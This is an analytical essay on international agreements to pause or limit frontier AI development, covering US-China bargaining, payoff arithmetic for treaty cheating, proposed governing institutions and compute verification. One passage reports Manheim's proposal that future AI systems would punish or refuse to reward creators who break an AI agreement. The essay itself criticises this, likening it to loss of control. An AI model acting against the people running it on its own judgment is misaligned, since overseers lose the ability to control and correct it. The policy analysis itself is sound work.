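The Montreal Protocol gave outsiders a reason to join. It needed only 11 ratifications to take effect, from countries that together used at least two-thirds of the world's supply of the controlled chemicals. Members then had to ban imports of those chemicals from non-members. Later they also had to ban exports of the chemicals to non-members, and imports from them of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose access to most of the market unless it proved that it was obeying the limits anyway, so the rule penalised the use of the chemicals more than the failure to sign.

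Every UN member eventually joined the protocol, and the trade limits were only one of the reasons. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to pay their costs. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Chemical companies in rich countries also had substitutes to sell. The protocol is therefore good evidence that trade limits work when combined with payments, but weaker evidence that they work alone.

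*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and others, adapts the idea to AI. Its certification scheme, mentioned earlier, resembles existing ones for aviation safety and money laundering controls. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified places, and could refuse to export specialised hardware to those places.

The export rule is the closer match to the Montreal Protocol, because advanced chips, like the ozone-destroying chemicals, are physical goods with few producers. The import rule would be much harder to apply, because a customs officer can check what is in a refrigerator's cooling system but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. The scheme also leaves out military AI, so it could not by itself reassure a government that feared a rival's weapons programme.

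The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and supporters of a deal disagree about how to use those restrictions. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". These plans may conflict. Controls that stay in place whatever China does can slow its companies, but they give Beijing no reason to sign a deal. To work as a participation condition, the controls would have to loosen when China joined.

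The leverage the United States gets from its chip exports may also shrink. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence, as China tries to build its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent thought China was probably many years behind. If so, the United States has time to bargain, but access to American chips becomes less valuable to China as its own chips improve.

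### When restraint pays

Suppose two states agree to hold back on AI. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 3. A state that cheats in secret gets 5. If both race openly, each gets only 1, because they spend heavily, take risks and end up roughly level.

Now suppose that the other side catches a cheat with probability *d*, and that both states then race. On average, cheating pays:

*d* × 1 + (1 − *d*) × 5 = 5 − 4*d*

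Complying pays 3, so restraint pays at least as well as cheating when *d* is 0.5 or more. The only punishment so far is "we stop if you stop", since the cheat loses nothing except the other side's restraint. If a cheat who is caught also suffers a penalty *F*, such as lost trade, cheating pays 5 − (4 + *F*)*d*, and restraint pays when:

*d* ≥ 2 ÷ (4 + *F*)

A penalty of 4 halves the required chance of detection, from 50% to 25%. A bigger prize has the opposite effect. This table gives the lowest chance of detection at which restraint pays:

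| Gain from secret cheating | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| 10 | 78% | 54% | 41% |
| 20 | 89% | 74% | 63% |

Some officials expect the country that wins the AI race to dominate all others. Deterring a government that expects this from breaking an agreement takes far better inspection, or far heavier penalties, than deterring one that expects only a modest commercial lead.

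Deterrence depends on the chance of catching a cheating state before its secret project succeeds. If inspectors had a 20% chance each year of finding such a project, they would have a 59% chance of finding one that took four years, which is enough to deter cheating in the original example. A project that took one year would probably succeed. Discovery may also come too late to undo the gain. If a state that was caught kept enough of a head start to make its outcome worth 2 instead of 1, the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 50% to 67%. If that outcome were worth 3, even a state certain to be caught would be no worse off than if it had complied.

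The same arithmetic applies to a state that already leads. If it expects 2 from open racing, "we stop if you stop" deters it only when detection is at least 67% likely, and if it expects more than 3, it has no reason to sign. According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because both powers can then expect to reach transformative AI at about the same time. On this view, China's short lag would favour a deal. But a close race also has a disadvantage, because a short burst of secret work could change who is ahead.

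Distrust matters less than one might expect if detection is good. Suppose a state receives a payoff of 0 when it complies and its rival cheats undetected, and it thinks the rival is as likely to cheat as to comply. It would then need a detection rate of 60%, instead of 50%, to make compliance worthwhile. The increase is small because inspection also protects the state that complies. This partly answers the objection that the United States and China cannot make a deal until they trust each other.

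The example leaves out the danger of the technology, which may matter most. Suppose a secret project has a one-in-ten chance of ending in a disaster, with a payoff of −20 for the cheating state. The average payoff from an undetected project is then 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 from complying. A government that believed this would comply even without inspectors, as long as it expected its rival to comply too. Much of the disagreement about whether a treaty could last therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

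The example also treats each state as one decision-maker, but a company might cheat without its government's knowledge, or a new president might value the prize differently. With more than two states, a third can collect the gain while the first two hold back.

### Amodei's ladder

Amodei, the most prominent supporter of a conditional pause, runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps, which companies and governments could take out of order. The first is access for outside evaluators, which Anthropic has already promised regardless of what its rivals do. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. This agreement would need government support because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. In the third, democratic governments would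 try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

The second and third steps depend on what rivals do, and the third includes the ladder of possible agreements with China described earlier. Its lowest rung, a ban on narrow dangerous uses, hardly needs a participation condition, because a government has its own reasons to stop people from making biological weapons with AI even if a rival state does not. Joint testing, possibly through a global standards body, is a greater concession, because companies would have to reveal something about models they have not released. The speed limit on AI that improves itself is the first rung at which a state would gain from cheating in secret. According to Huamani and Chan, Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage",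 and compared the limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with enough to deter the other.

The comparison with missile limits helps explain why rivals might accept a limit on AI research when they would never accept a full stop. But missiles are easier to count than improvements to software, and a few extra missiles rarely changed the balance, whereas a hidden lead in self-improving AI could keep growing. Caps also push competition into areas they don't cover. After the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers in 1972, both put more warheads on each missile. A speed limit on one form of AI research might similarly shift competition to other forms.

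Amodei's view of a full stop shifted during 2026. In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democracies all stopped, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", and saw no way to persuade them to stop. In the November essay, Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. On 6 December, Amodei wrote on X that "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China" would be worth doing. Amodei called the chances "very low", particularly of keeping it going for long, but added that "we should try" (The News International, *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026).

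The single condition described in Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) has at least two parts. China must take part, and others must be able to check that it has stopped. Amodei opposed a pause by the United States alone. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported that he thought another outcome was more realistic, in which democracies constrain China through security measures and export controls while China limits its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party. That would be a slowdown without an agreement between the two sides.

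Anthropic's commitments that don't depend on others are more modest. Besides admitting evaluators and delaying its latest model, it has promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called this hopelessly inadequate and compared it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström supposed, for argument's sake, that six more generations of models separate the take-off of self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei described the 14 days as a first small step and hopes that slowing down could gain a year or two for safety research. The time beyond those 84 days is roughly the part that depends on other companies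 and states.

### Who moves first

If the United States will stop only when China does, and China only when the United States does, both can continue and blame each other. The history of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty supports this objection. Russia cited the United States' failure to ratify when it withdrew its own ratification, and many analysts think China is waiting for the US Senate to approve the treaty before ratifying.

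American officials already argue this way. Lawfare quotes Vice President Vance as fearing that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that in military AI "speed wins". When reporters asked about Amodei's proposal on 8 December, Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry called for "genuine multilateralism" and governance "based on broad consensus", The News International reported. Her answer leaves room for a deal, but she did not accept a pause or name a limit that China would observe.

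A conditional offer can break a deadlock if the state making it also takes a first step. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". The United States was already holding back, so the Soviet Union did not have to trust a promise about the future. The two countries and Britain agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty the following month. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and asked Moscow to respond. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, without a treaty or inspections.

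American officials later doubted, however, that Russia had carried out everything it promised in 1991. An earlier informal halt to nuclear testing, which began in 1958, collapsed in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing, citing among its reasons the tests of France, which had never joined the halt. An AI pause between the United States and China would face the same problem if a laboratory in a third country did not join.

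A first step is easier to take when it can be reversed. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. If so, the United States could pause its largest training runs for two months, for example, and invite China to do the same. If China refused, the United States could resume, probably with most of its lead intact. Two months would gain little time for research, but it would test whether China was willing to respond. Chinese leaders might, however, see a short pause as a trick that required no sacrifice from the United States.

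*America First*, an essay on Substack, raises the possibility that the United States could slow its AI development without waiting for China. Some people who warn that China will overtake the United States also say that Chinese companies progress by copying public American models. If their progress depends on American progress, slowing American models alone might slow China too, without a treaty. The argument can be only partly true, because a company that learns from American models could also do original research, and would have more reason to once there was less to copy. But to the extent that it holds, the United States would risk less by moving first, and could take small steps without insisting that China participate.

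### What the United States and China have agreed

Before the United States and China discussed AI in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that nobody should expect a treaty but that the two governments should share their fears about losing control of AI and begin to discuss slowing it down. President Trump then hosted Xi Jinping for a three-day summit, after which the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

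"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the U.S.-China dialogue of that name is not specifically about systems that surpass humans. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the announcement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. A runaway AI agent that attacked Chinese companies from an American data centre would seem to qualify, but a failed safety test inside an American laboratory might not, although it could give earlier warning.

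China's statement also mentioned a mechanism for incidents and a dialogue in November. The two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing saw the emphasis on regular official contact as an attempt to make relations less dependent on the two leaders.

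Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope of the agreement is uncertain because Bessent described it in two ways. He said in one version that humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other that AI must not act alone in "major military actions", which might still allow AI to choose smaller targets by itself. President Biden and Xi had already affirmed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both versions of Bessent's account go beyond nuclear weapons.

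None of this appears to bind either country under international law. A fact sheet and a press statement describe what governments intend to do. A memorandum of understanding can be a treaty if the parties mean it to create legal duties, but governments usually choose that form to avoid them. Public statements occasionally bind a state, as France's did on nuclear testing, but Bessent's summary on television is much weaker evidence. It gives no agreed wording and no sign that either leader meant to accept a legal duty.

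| Step | Form reported | Limit on developing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Announcements by both governments | None |
| Channel for AI incidents | Announcements by both governments | None |
| Military crisis communications | Memorandum to be signed | None |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's account of a conversation | None, only a limit on use |

The steps could still make later conditional commitments workable. A state that intends to stop only while the other stops needs a way to ask about suspicious activity before concluding that the other has cheated, and the incident channel could provide one if both states agreed to use it that way. The two countries are still competing, and in the week of the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including chips they rent in overseas data centres.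 Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and said American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Threats in place of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centre. The threat of sabotage would deter every state from trying. The paper argues that great powers already deter each other in this way, and urges them to make the arrangement more stable by spelling out how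 they would escalate and by building large data centres far from cities.

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is conditional on what the rival does, but it needs no ratification or trust. In the payoff example, sabotage adds a heavy penalty and destroys the head start that a cheat might keep. The attacker still has to find the project, recognise what it is and act in time. That is harder than in nuclear deterrence, where a state retaliates for an attack that everyone can see, because AI may approach the dangerous level gradually, in a data centre that also runs ordinary products. A state might have to choose between waiting for proof, which could come too late, and acting on suspicion, which could mean bombing a harmless business and starting a war with a nuclear power.

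Bombing a data centre would also normally break the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Because the threat targets bids for dominance, two rivals could build dangerous systems at the same speed without provoking each other. Under a treaty with a compute limit, each side would at least know which activity might bring a response, so the threat would probably work better as support for an agreement than as a replacement for one.

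*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes relying on future AI systems to enforce agreements on AI. Companies, governments and the public would declare that anyone who breaks a widely endorsed agreement should lose more than they gain by it. The declaration would set no limits of its own. Future AI systems would learn about it from their training data, and a developer would find it hard to hide it from them. A superintelligence that shared human values would understand that its creators had broken the agreement, and could refuse to reward them or could punish them. The paper argues that building a superintelligence without those values would be foolish regardless of any penalty.

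Manheim's penalty would apply when a state cheats and inspectors fail to catch it. In the payoff example, suppose the state thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its own AI will cut the gain from 5 to 1. The average gain from undetected cheating then falls to 4, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 50% to 33%. Not everyone would have to endorse the declaration, since even a state that rejected it would have to worry about how its own AI would behave.

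The scheme is weakest against a developer that believes it can build AI that will obey its developer and ignore outside agreements. Manheim answers that such a system would be untrustworthy and disastrous for its creators too, but a government confident in its engineers may disagree, and such governments are the most tempted to cheat. The scheme also requires an AI that will act against the people running it, which is close to the loss of control that an agreement is meant to prevent. A developer trying to keep its system under human control might remove that tendency in good faith. Manheim accepts that the declaration could not ensure safety but expects it to shift incentives "at least marginally".

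## Who decides: the institutions proposed

A promise to stop if a rival stops does not specify who decides when to stop. An institution could set the compute threshold, judge the evidence about a model, inspect data centres, order a pause, or build advanced AI itself. The proposals assign these five powers very differently, and most do not explain how members would vote.

A hypothetical case helps to compare the proposed institutions. An American AI company is partway through a training run when its own tests show that the model can do most of the work of an AI researcher. The company reports this and plans to start using the model to develop its successor in three weeks. Someone has to decide whether training should stop and whether the company may use what it has already trained. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before any company reaches this point, because AI that automates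 AI research could shorten the path to superintelligence.

### Two governments and a technical body

Scher and colleagues propose putting the United States and China in charge. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could admit other countries later. The council would pay for the organisation, appoint its director-general and approve inspections of suspected sites. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto anything the technical body did. The council could invite other governments to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they would have no vote.

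The technical body would do the daily work of tracking chips, monitoring training and keeping the list of approved training methods. When delay would create a security risk, its director-general could immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

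In the example, the run would probably exceed the cap and be illegal from the start. If better algorithms let a smaller, approved run produce the same ability, the technical body could order a pause the day it found out. The order could cover a whole class of training runs and so stop the company's competitors too. To keep the company from using the unfinished model for research, the director-general could widen the definition of restricted research for 30 days.

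The veto is the draft's weak point because it has no exception for pause orders. Read literally, the draft would let the United States cancel a pause on its own laboratory. An American negotiator might insist on that power, which would worry a Chinese negotiator. The draft could deny each country a veto over pauses on its own territory, but then the United States would have to accept that a technical body could halt its leading company.

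*Article III*, the companion draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, spreads the votes much more widely. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference in which every party has one vote. A council of 15 would have five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. The council would decide most matters by majority, and it would vote on a technical change if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours.

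If all 15 members voted, eight votes would be enough, so the ten elected members could outvote the five permanent ones. If only the required minimum of ten were present and voting, six votes would be enough. The council could therefore keep an emergency limit in force against the wishes of both the United States and China, provided that both countries were willing to obey it.

### A network of national institutes

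Under the proposal by Scholefield and colleagues, AI safety institutes would set the threshold, test the models and decide whether a risk is acceptable. These could be existing institutes or new ones that governments set up at home. An international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states. In the paper's abstract, the network of institutes has "authority to pause development", but in the detailed recommendations, states are responsible for the pause. The difference would matter if a government disagreed with its own institute.

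The proposal does not specify how many institutes must find a risk unacceptable. If only the American institute's finding counted in the example, the United States would be judging its own company. If any institute's finding counted, a Chinese institute could stop an American laboratory. If all had to agree, a single institute could block the rest, and the treaty would miss a larger number of dangerous models.

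Three weeks might be enough for one round of tests, but would leave little time to dispute the results. The American institute could start quickly if it already had access to the model. A foreign institute without the same access might have to accept the American results or have no results at all.

China's place in the network is also unsettled. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote in early 2025, China had no official national institute, but researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. An agreement would have to specify which of them could make findings that bind China. Other researchers have suggested regional institutes for countries without the money or expertise to test models.

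### An agency modelled on the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its 35-member board decides most questions by majority, and no member has a veto. In June 2025, the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, although Russia and China voted against. The board cannot close a nuclear plant, but it can report a country to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

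PauseAI wants a safety agency similar to the IAEA, under a treaty that every UN member would sign. Developers would need the agency's approval to start new training runs or release models, a power the IAEA lacks. A version of the proposal quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering would also let a "sufficiently large coalition" of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one, and object to its instructions or values. Smaller states could therefore block a deployment together, though the quoted text does not give the number of countries required.

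Under the treaty that Miotti and Wasil drafted, governments would promise to negotiate in good faith to create an agency that would verify compliance, adjust the thresholds and research how to control powerful AI. Until the agency exists, a yearly conference would review the thresholds. The draft has no voting rules for either body.

A promise to negotiate in good faith can go unfulfilled for a long time. The nuclear powers promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to negotiate on disarmament, and they still have thousands of warheads. That treaty could at least assign inspections to the IAEA, which was already more than ten years old. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that no equivalent body exists for AI, so an AI treaty has to create one.

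In the example, the company would need approval from PauseAI's agency for its next training run, so a slow agency would delay the run. This would be an advantage over a body that has to order a pause, because the run could go ahead while that body was deciding. Whether the company could use its current model internally would depend on whether internal use counted as deployment.

Under the draft by Miotti and Wasil, the United States would have to report the suspected danger to the Security Council and stop the work itself, using the emergency plans it had tested. Leaders could also use an international hotline. But if the United States refused to act, it could veto any Security Council resolution against it.

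### A body that certifies states

An international organisation could also oversee countries instead of companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would judge whether each country's laws and regulators met common standards. Those standards could require licences for large training runs, for the companies conducting them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

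One model for the AI organisation is the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses national controls on money laundering against 11 outcomes and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The AI organisation could start without a treaty, relying on the trade restrictions described earlier. Countries that could not afford their own regulator could ask it to monitor their companies.

Trager and colleagues propose this design partly because they fear a government might use international monitoring to spy on a rival's most advanced laboratories. Under their scheme, American officials would deal with American companies, and the international staff would assess how well those officials did their job.

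The board of the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would include states with and without frontier AI, technical experts and civil society groups. It might reserve seats for whichever countries had the most advanced AI at the time, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues leave the voting rules open. They also don't settle whether the organisation should belong to the UN, because the Security Council's permanent members all want to keep nuclear weapons from other countries but have less in common on AI.

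In the example, the organisation might never hear about the model. An American regulator would decide, as quickly as American law allowed. If the regulator did nothing, the organisation could review the country's certificate, but a Financial Action Task Force evaluation takes up to 18 months. The scheme would do more good by giving countries a reason to have a competent regulator in place before such a report arrived.

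### One laboratory with the sole right to build

The most centralised plan would let governments develop advanced AI together and forbid everyone else to do so. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed it in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, where "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI. A single laboratory would have the sole right to train models using more than a set amount of computation, for which they suggested 10^24 FLOP. Member states would make cloud companies block larger training runs everywhere else.

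MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for safer designs. They would build more capable models only after proving the existing ones safe. The laboratory would keep its computers off the internet, divide its staff into groups that each knew only part of the work, and perhaps be located in a neutral country such as Singapore. Every state could join and share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines, but only selected researchers would see the most sensitive work.

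Bilge's treaty also includes a joint laboratory, which would handle training above 10^23 FLOP. The treaty's absolute cap would still apply to the laboratory, whereas MAGIC would have no fixed upper limit.

If MAGIC existed, the company in the example could not lawfully have trained its model. If MAGIC's own researchers had trained it, their director could stop the run immediately, without waiting for a foreign tester or a vote. But the paper does not explain who could overrule the director, or how member states would learn of a danger that the staff chose not to report. Rules on both points would matter more here than in any other design, because one institution would both build the model and judge it.

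### Members, votes and vetoes

| Proposal | Members | Voting | Main powers | Who can block a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: council and technical body | United States and China at first | Consensus | Sets limits, inspects, orders pauses | Either country |
| If Anyone Builds It: International Superintelligence Agency | All parties, with a council of 15 | Mostly by majority | Sets limits, inspects | Eight council members, if all vote |
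| Scholefield and colleagues: network of institutes | Institutes of the participating states | Not specified | Sets threshold, tests models, judges risk | In practice, the developer's government |
| PauseAI: safety agency | All UN members | Not specified | Approves training and deployment | A large coalition, for deployments |
| Miotti and Wasil: agency to be negotiated | Parties to the treaty | Not specified | Adjusts thresholds, verifies, researches control | Not specified |
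| Trager and colleagues: certifying organisation | States, with experts and civil society on the board | Not specified | Sets standards, certifies states | Not specified |
| Hausenloy and colleagues: MAGIC | Any state that joins | Not specified | Builds advanced AI while members ban it elsewhere | Not specified |

### What happens when members cannot agree

A standing limit and a trigger need different institutions because deadlock has opposite effects on them. A cap stays in force while members disagree about changing it, and inspectors keep checking against the same number, but training continues while members disagree about whether a model has set off a trigger.

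A cap still weakens during a long deadlock because algorithms keep improving, so a country that vetoes every reduction effectively loosens the limit. Negotiators could prevent this by having the cap fall each year to a third of its previous level, in line with the usual rate of algorithmic progress, unless the council agreed to stop the reduction. A veto would then keep the limit tight by blocking that agreement. Inspectors would do most of the remaining work, and the institution could make decisions slowly.

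A trigger-based treaty needs a body that can decide within days whether the trigger has been met. That body's testers would need access before an alarm, because arranging access could use up the three weeks. The body would also need the power to halt work while the testers finished. None of the proposals for trigger-based treaties includes such a temporary order, but the MIRI draft's 30-day emergency power could serve as a model. One institute's finding could start a 30-day pause, which would end unless others confirmed the danger.

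Making pauses temporary would make false alarms less harmful. Letting any one institute stop work catches more dangerous models but also stops more safe ones, and governments might tolerate that if a mistake delayed a company by a month. They would still have to prevent an institute from issuing one pause after another to slow a foreign rival.

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspection the default. When one country demands an inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours. The MIRI draft instead requires the consensus of its council to inspect a suspected site, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself.

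### Great-power control or equal votes

Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council on the grounds that the United States and China lead in AI, that no agreement would work without both, and that a body with few members can change its rules quickly. Their reasoning fits the finding by Hoffman's team that treaties with fewer negotiators seemed to do better.

The two countries could too easily agree to raise the cap, while other countries, which would bear the same risk, had no vote. In the companion draft's conference, the two countries would have two votes out of perhaps 190, which would protect the others but give the leading powers a reason to stay out.

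Taiwan complicates the question of membership because it produces most of the world's AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following nuclear practice. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement for AI would let Taiwan help enforce the limits, but it would have no vote on them.

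An agreement could let a simple majority of members tighten a limit for a short time, but require the consent of the United States, China and most other members to loosen it. The two countries could each face temporary restrictions they opposed, but neither could relax the rules alone or in a private deal with the other. That seems a better compromise than either MIRI-related draft, though governments might reject even a temporary loss of control.

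### One joint laboratory or none

Supporters of a joint laboratory argue that it would end the race between companies and still let researchers study powerful models. They say it would also give states a reason to join, since countries that could never build frontier AI alone would share in the results. Some researchers add that it would attract technical experts whom an inspection agency might struggle to hire.

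The main objection to a joint laboratory such as MAGIC is that international ownership does not make a dangerous system safe. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including an international body, knows how to make advanced AI reliably share human values. Scholefield and colleagues refuse to exempt a joint laboratory from their treaty. If a limit is low enough to be clearly safe, MAGIC would, by exceeding it, take the risk that the limit exists to prevent. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that MAGIC would stop whenever it could not prove a model safe, but no one yet has a method for proving this.

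Keeping MAGIC's work secret is another difficulty. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the United States kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 to 1946, though it employed about 130,000 people at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, gave details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. A leak from MAGIC could be worse than one from a company. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that MAGIC's methods for getting the same ability from smaller models could, if they spread, make the largest models much more powerful.

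The paper also concedes that a single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than several with different approaches, and suggests a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. International science can be slow. The members of ITER, a fusion project the paper cites as a precedent, signed their agreement in 2006, and the schedule announced in 2024 put the start of research operations in 2034. Until a joint laboratory opened, countries that had joined would simply be under a ban.

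Governments argued about this kind of monopoly in 1946, when the United States proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, with no veto to protect countries that broke the rules. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before the controls began, while the United States wanted the controls first. An international AI laboratory would raise the same problem, since American companies would have to hand over their lead before anyone knew whether the arrangement worked.

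Some joint projects would not include rivals. *An international project to develop AGI*, from the research nonprofit Forethought, focuses on a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* finds this more feasible than a UN-led project and less vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council. But it would be less legitimate and less likely to include China, whose absence could lead to racing or conflict. Forethought tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives. A coalition without China would not solve the problem that MAGIC addresses, because China could continue its own programme.

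The disagreement is partly about when joint development should begin. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their limits. They would accept joint development after researchers had made progress on safety, while Hausenloy and colleagues would use it to make that progress. A joint laboratory bound by a cap, as in Bilge's treaty, is an intermediate option. It could study models somewhat larger than companies may build, but it would not be allowed to keep scaling up.

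### National or international testers

National testers have security clearances and can work with companies under domestic law, but their findings may not convince a rival country, which will suspect them of protecting their own industry. International testers would be easier to trust, but giving them access to models would be harder because the weights are extremely valuable and easy to copy.

Inspections would expose fewer valuable secrets under the MIRI cap than under a trigger. American and Chinese inspectors enforcing the cap would examine training runs well below today's frontier, while testers under a trigger must examine the most advanced models in the world. The conditional treaty places fewer demands on developers at first than the cap does, but it would require much deeper access to their best work.

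One solution would be for foreign experts to watch the home institute's tests without touching the model. They could choose some of the questions, see the answers and check that nobody had left out a result. They could not easily tell whether the company had supplied a weakened version of the model, so they would still depend on the home institute to check this.

### What exists in late 2026

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research once a year. Their mandate excludes military AI, and their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel could help governments agree on how close AI is to automating research, much as the UN's climate panel has helped them agree on global warming. It cannot inspect a laboratory or decide that a model is too dangerous.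 The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

The safety institutes have their own network, which nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024. Britain and the United States were among the founders, but China was not. The members compare testing methods and have run joint exercises. In December 2025 they changed "AI Safety Institutes" in the network's name to "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". Cooperation is voluntary, and the network has no power to demand access to a model or stop a training run.

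If the laboratory in the example reported its model now, the American institute could test it with the company's agreement and share what it learned with the network. The UN panel could discuss the evidence in its next annual report, long after the three weeks. The company would decide for itself whether to continue, unless the American government found a domestic power to use, as it did with export controls in June.

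## Checking compliance and answering violations

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that a company did the computing it reported, that the reported work obeyed the rules, that its known data centres did no other work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A cheat will try to evade whichever check is weakest. If three of them would catch a violation 95% of the time and the fourth only 40%, the real chance of detection is about 40%, and spending more on the other three won't raise it.

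The difficulty also depends on what an agreement limits. From easiest to hardest:

| What inspectors check | What makes it easy or hard | State of the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI chips are | Chips are physical goods with few makers | Ready for large sites, doubtful for small or hidden ones |
| How much compute a training run used | Chips can train a new model or run an old one | Possible with inspectors on site, early tests of sensors |
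| What an evaluation showed | Developers could hand over the wrong model | Pilot projects |
| Whether a research ban is kept | A few people with ordinary computers may be enough | Interviews and informers |
| How fast AI is improving AI | The work looks like ordinary use of a model | No established method |

### Finding the chips that exist

Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to find every cluster above the limit of 16 H100s, move it into a declared site and register its chips. They would start with the biggest clusters, which can break the training cap soonest and are the easiest to see. This table gives Scher and colleagues' ratings of four methods that one country could use to check another's register:

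| H100s in cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Satellite images | Power use | Inspections | Sales records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Weak | None | Strong | Strong |
| 100 | 4 months | None | None | Strong | Strong |
| 16 | 2 years | None | None | Weak | Strong |

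One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home. A cluster of 100,000 needs as much electricity as a small city, and its transmission lines are visible in satellite images. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a state could try to hide such a site by building it underground or inside a power plant, or by pumping its heat into a large body of water. The state could also disguise the site as another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter, since a data centre is easy to recognise from the inside.

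Sales records can reveal chip holdings of any size, but only if the chips were bought openly. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. At the speed they assume, 100,000 H100s working together could do 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap, in 12 days. The smuggled chips are probably scattered among many owners, but inspectors cannot confirm that a register is complete when the number of missing chips could be anywhere from 100,000 to 1 million.

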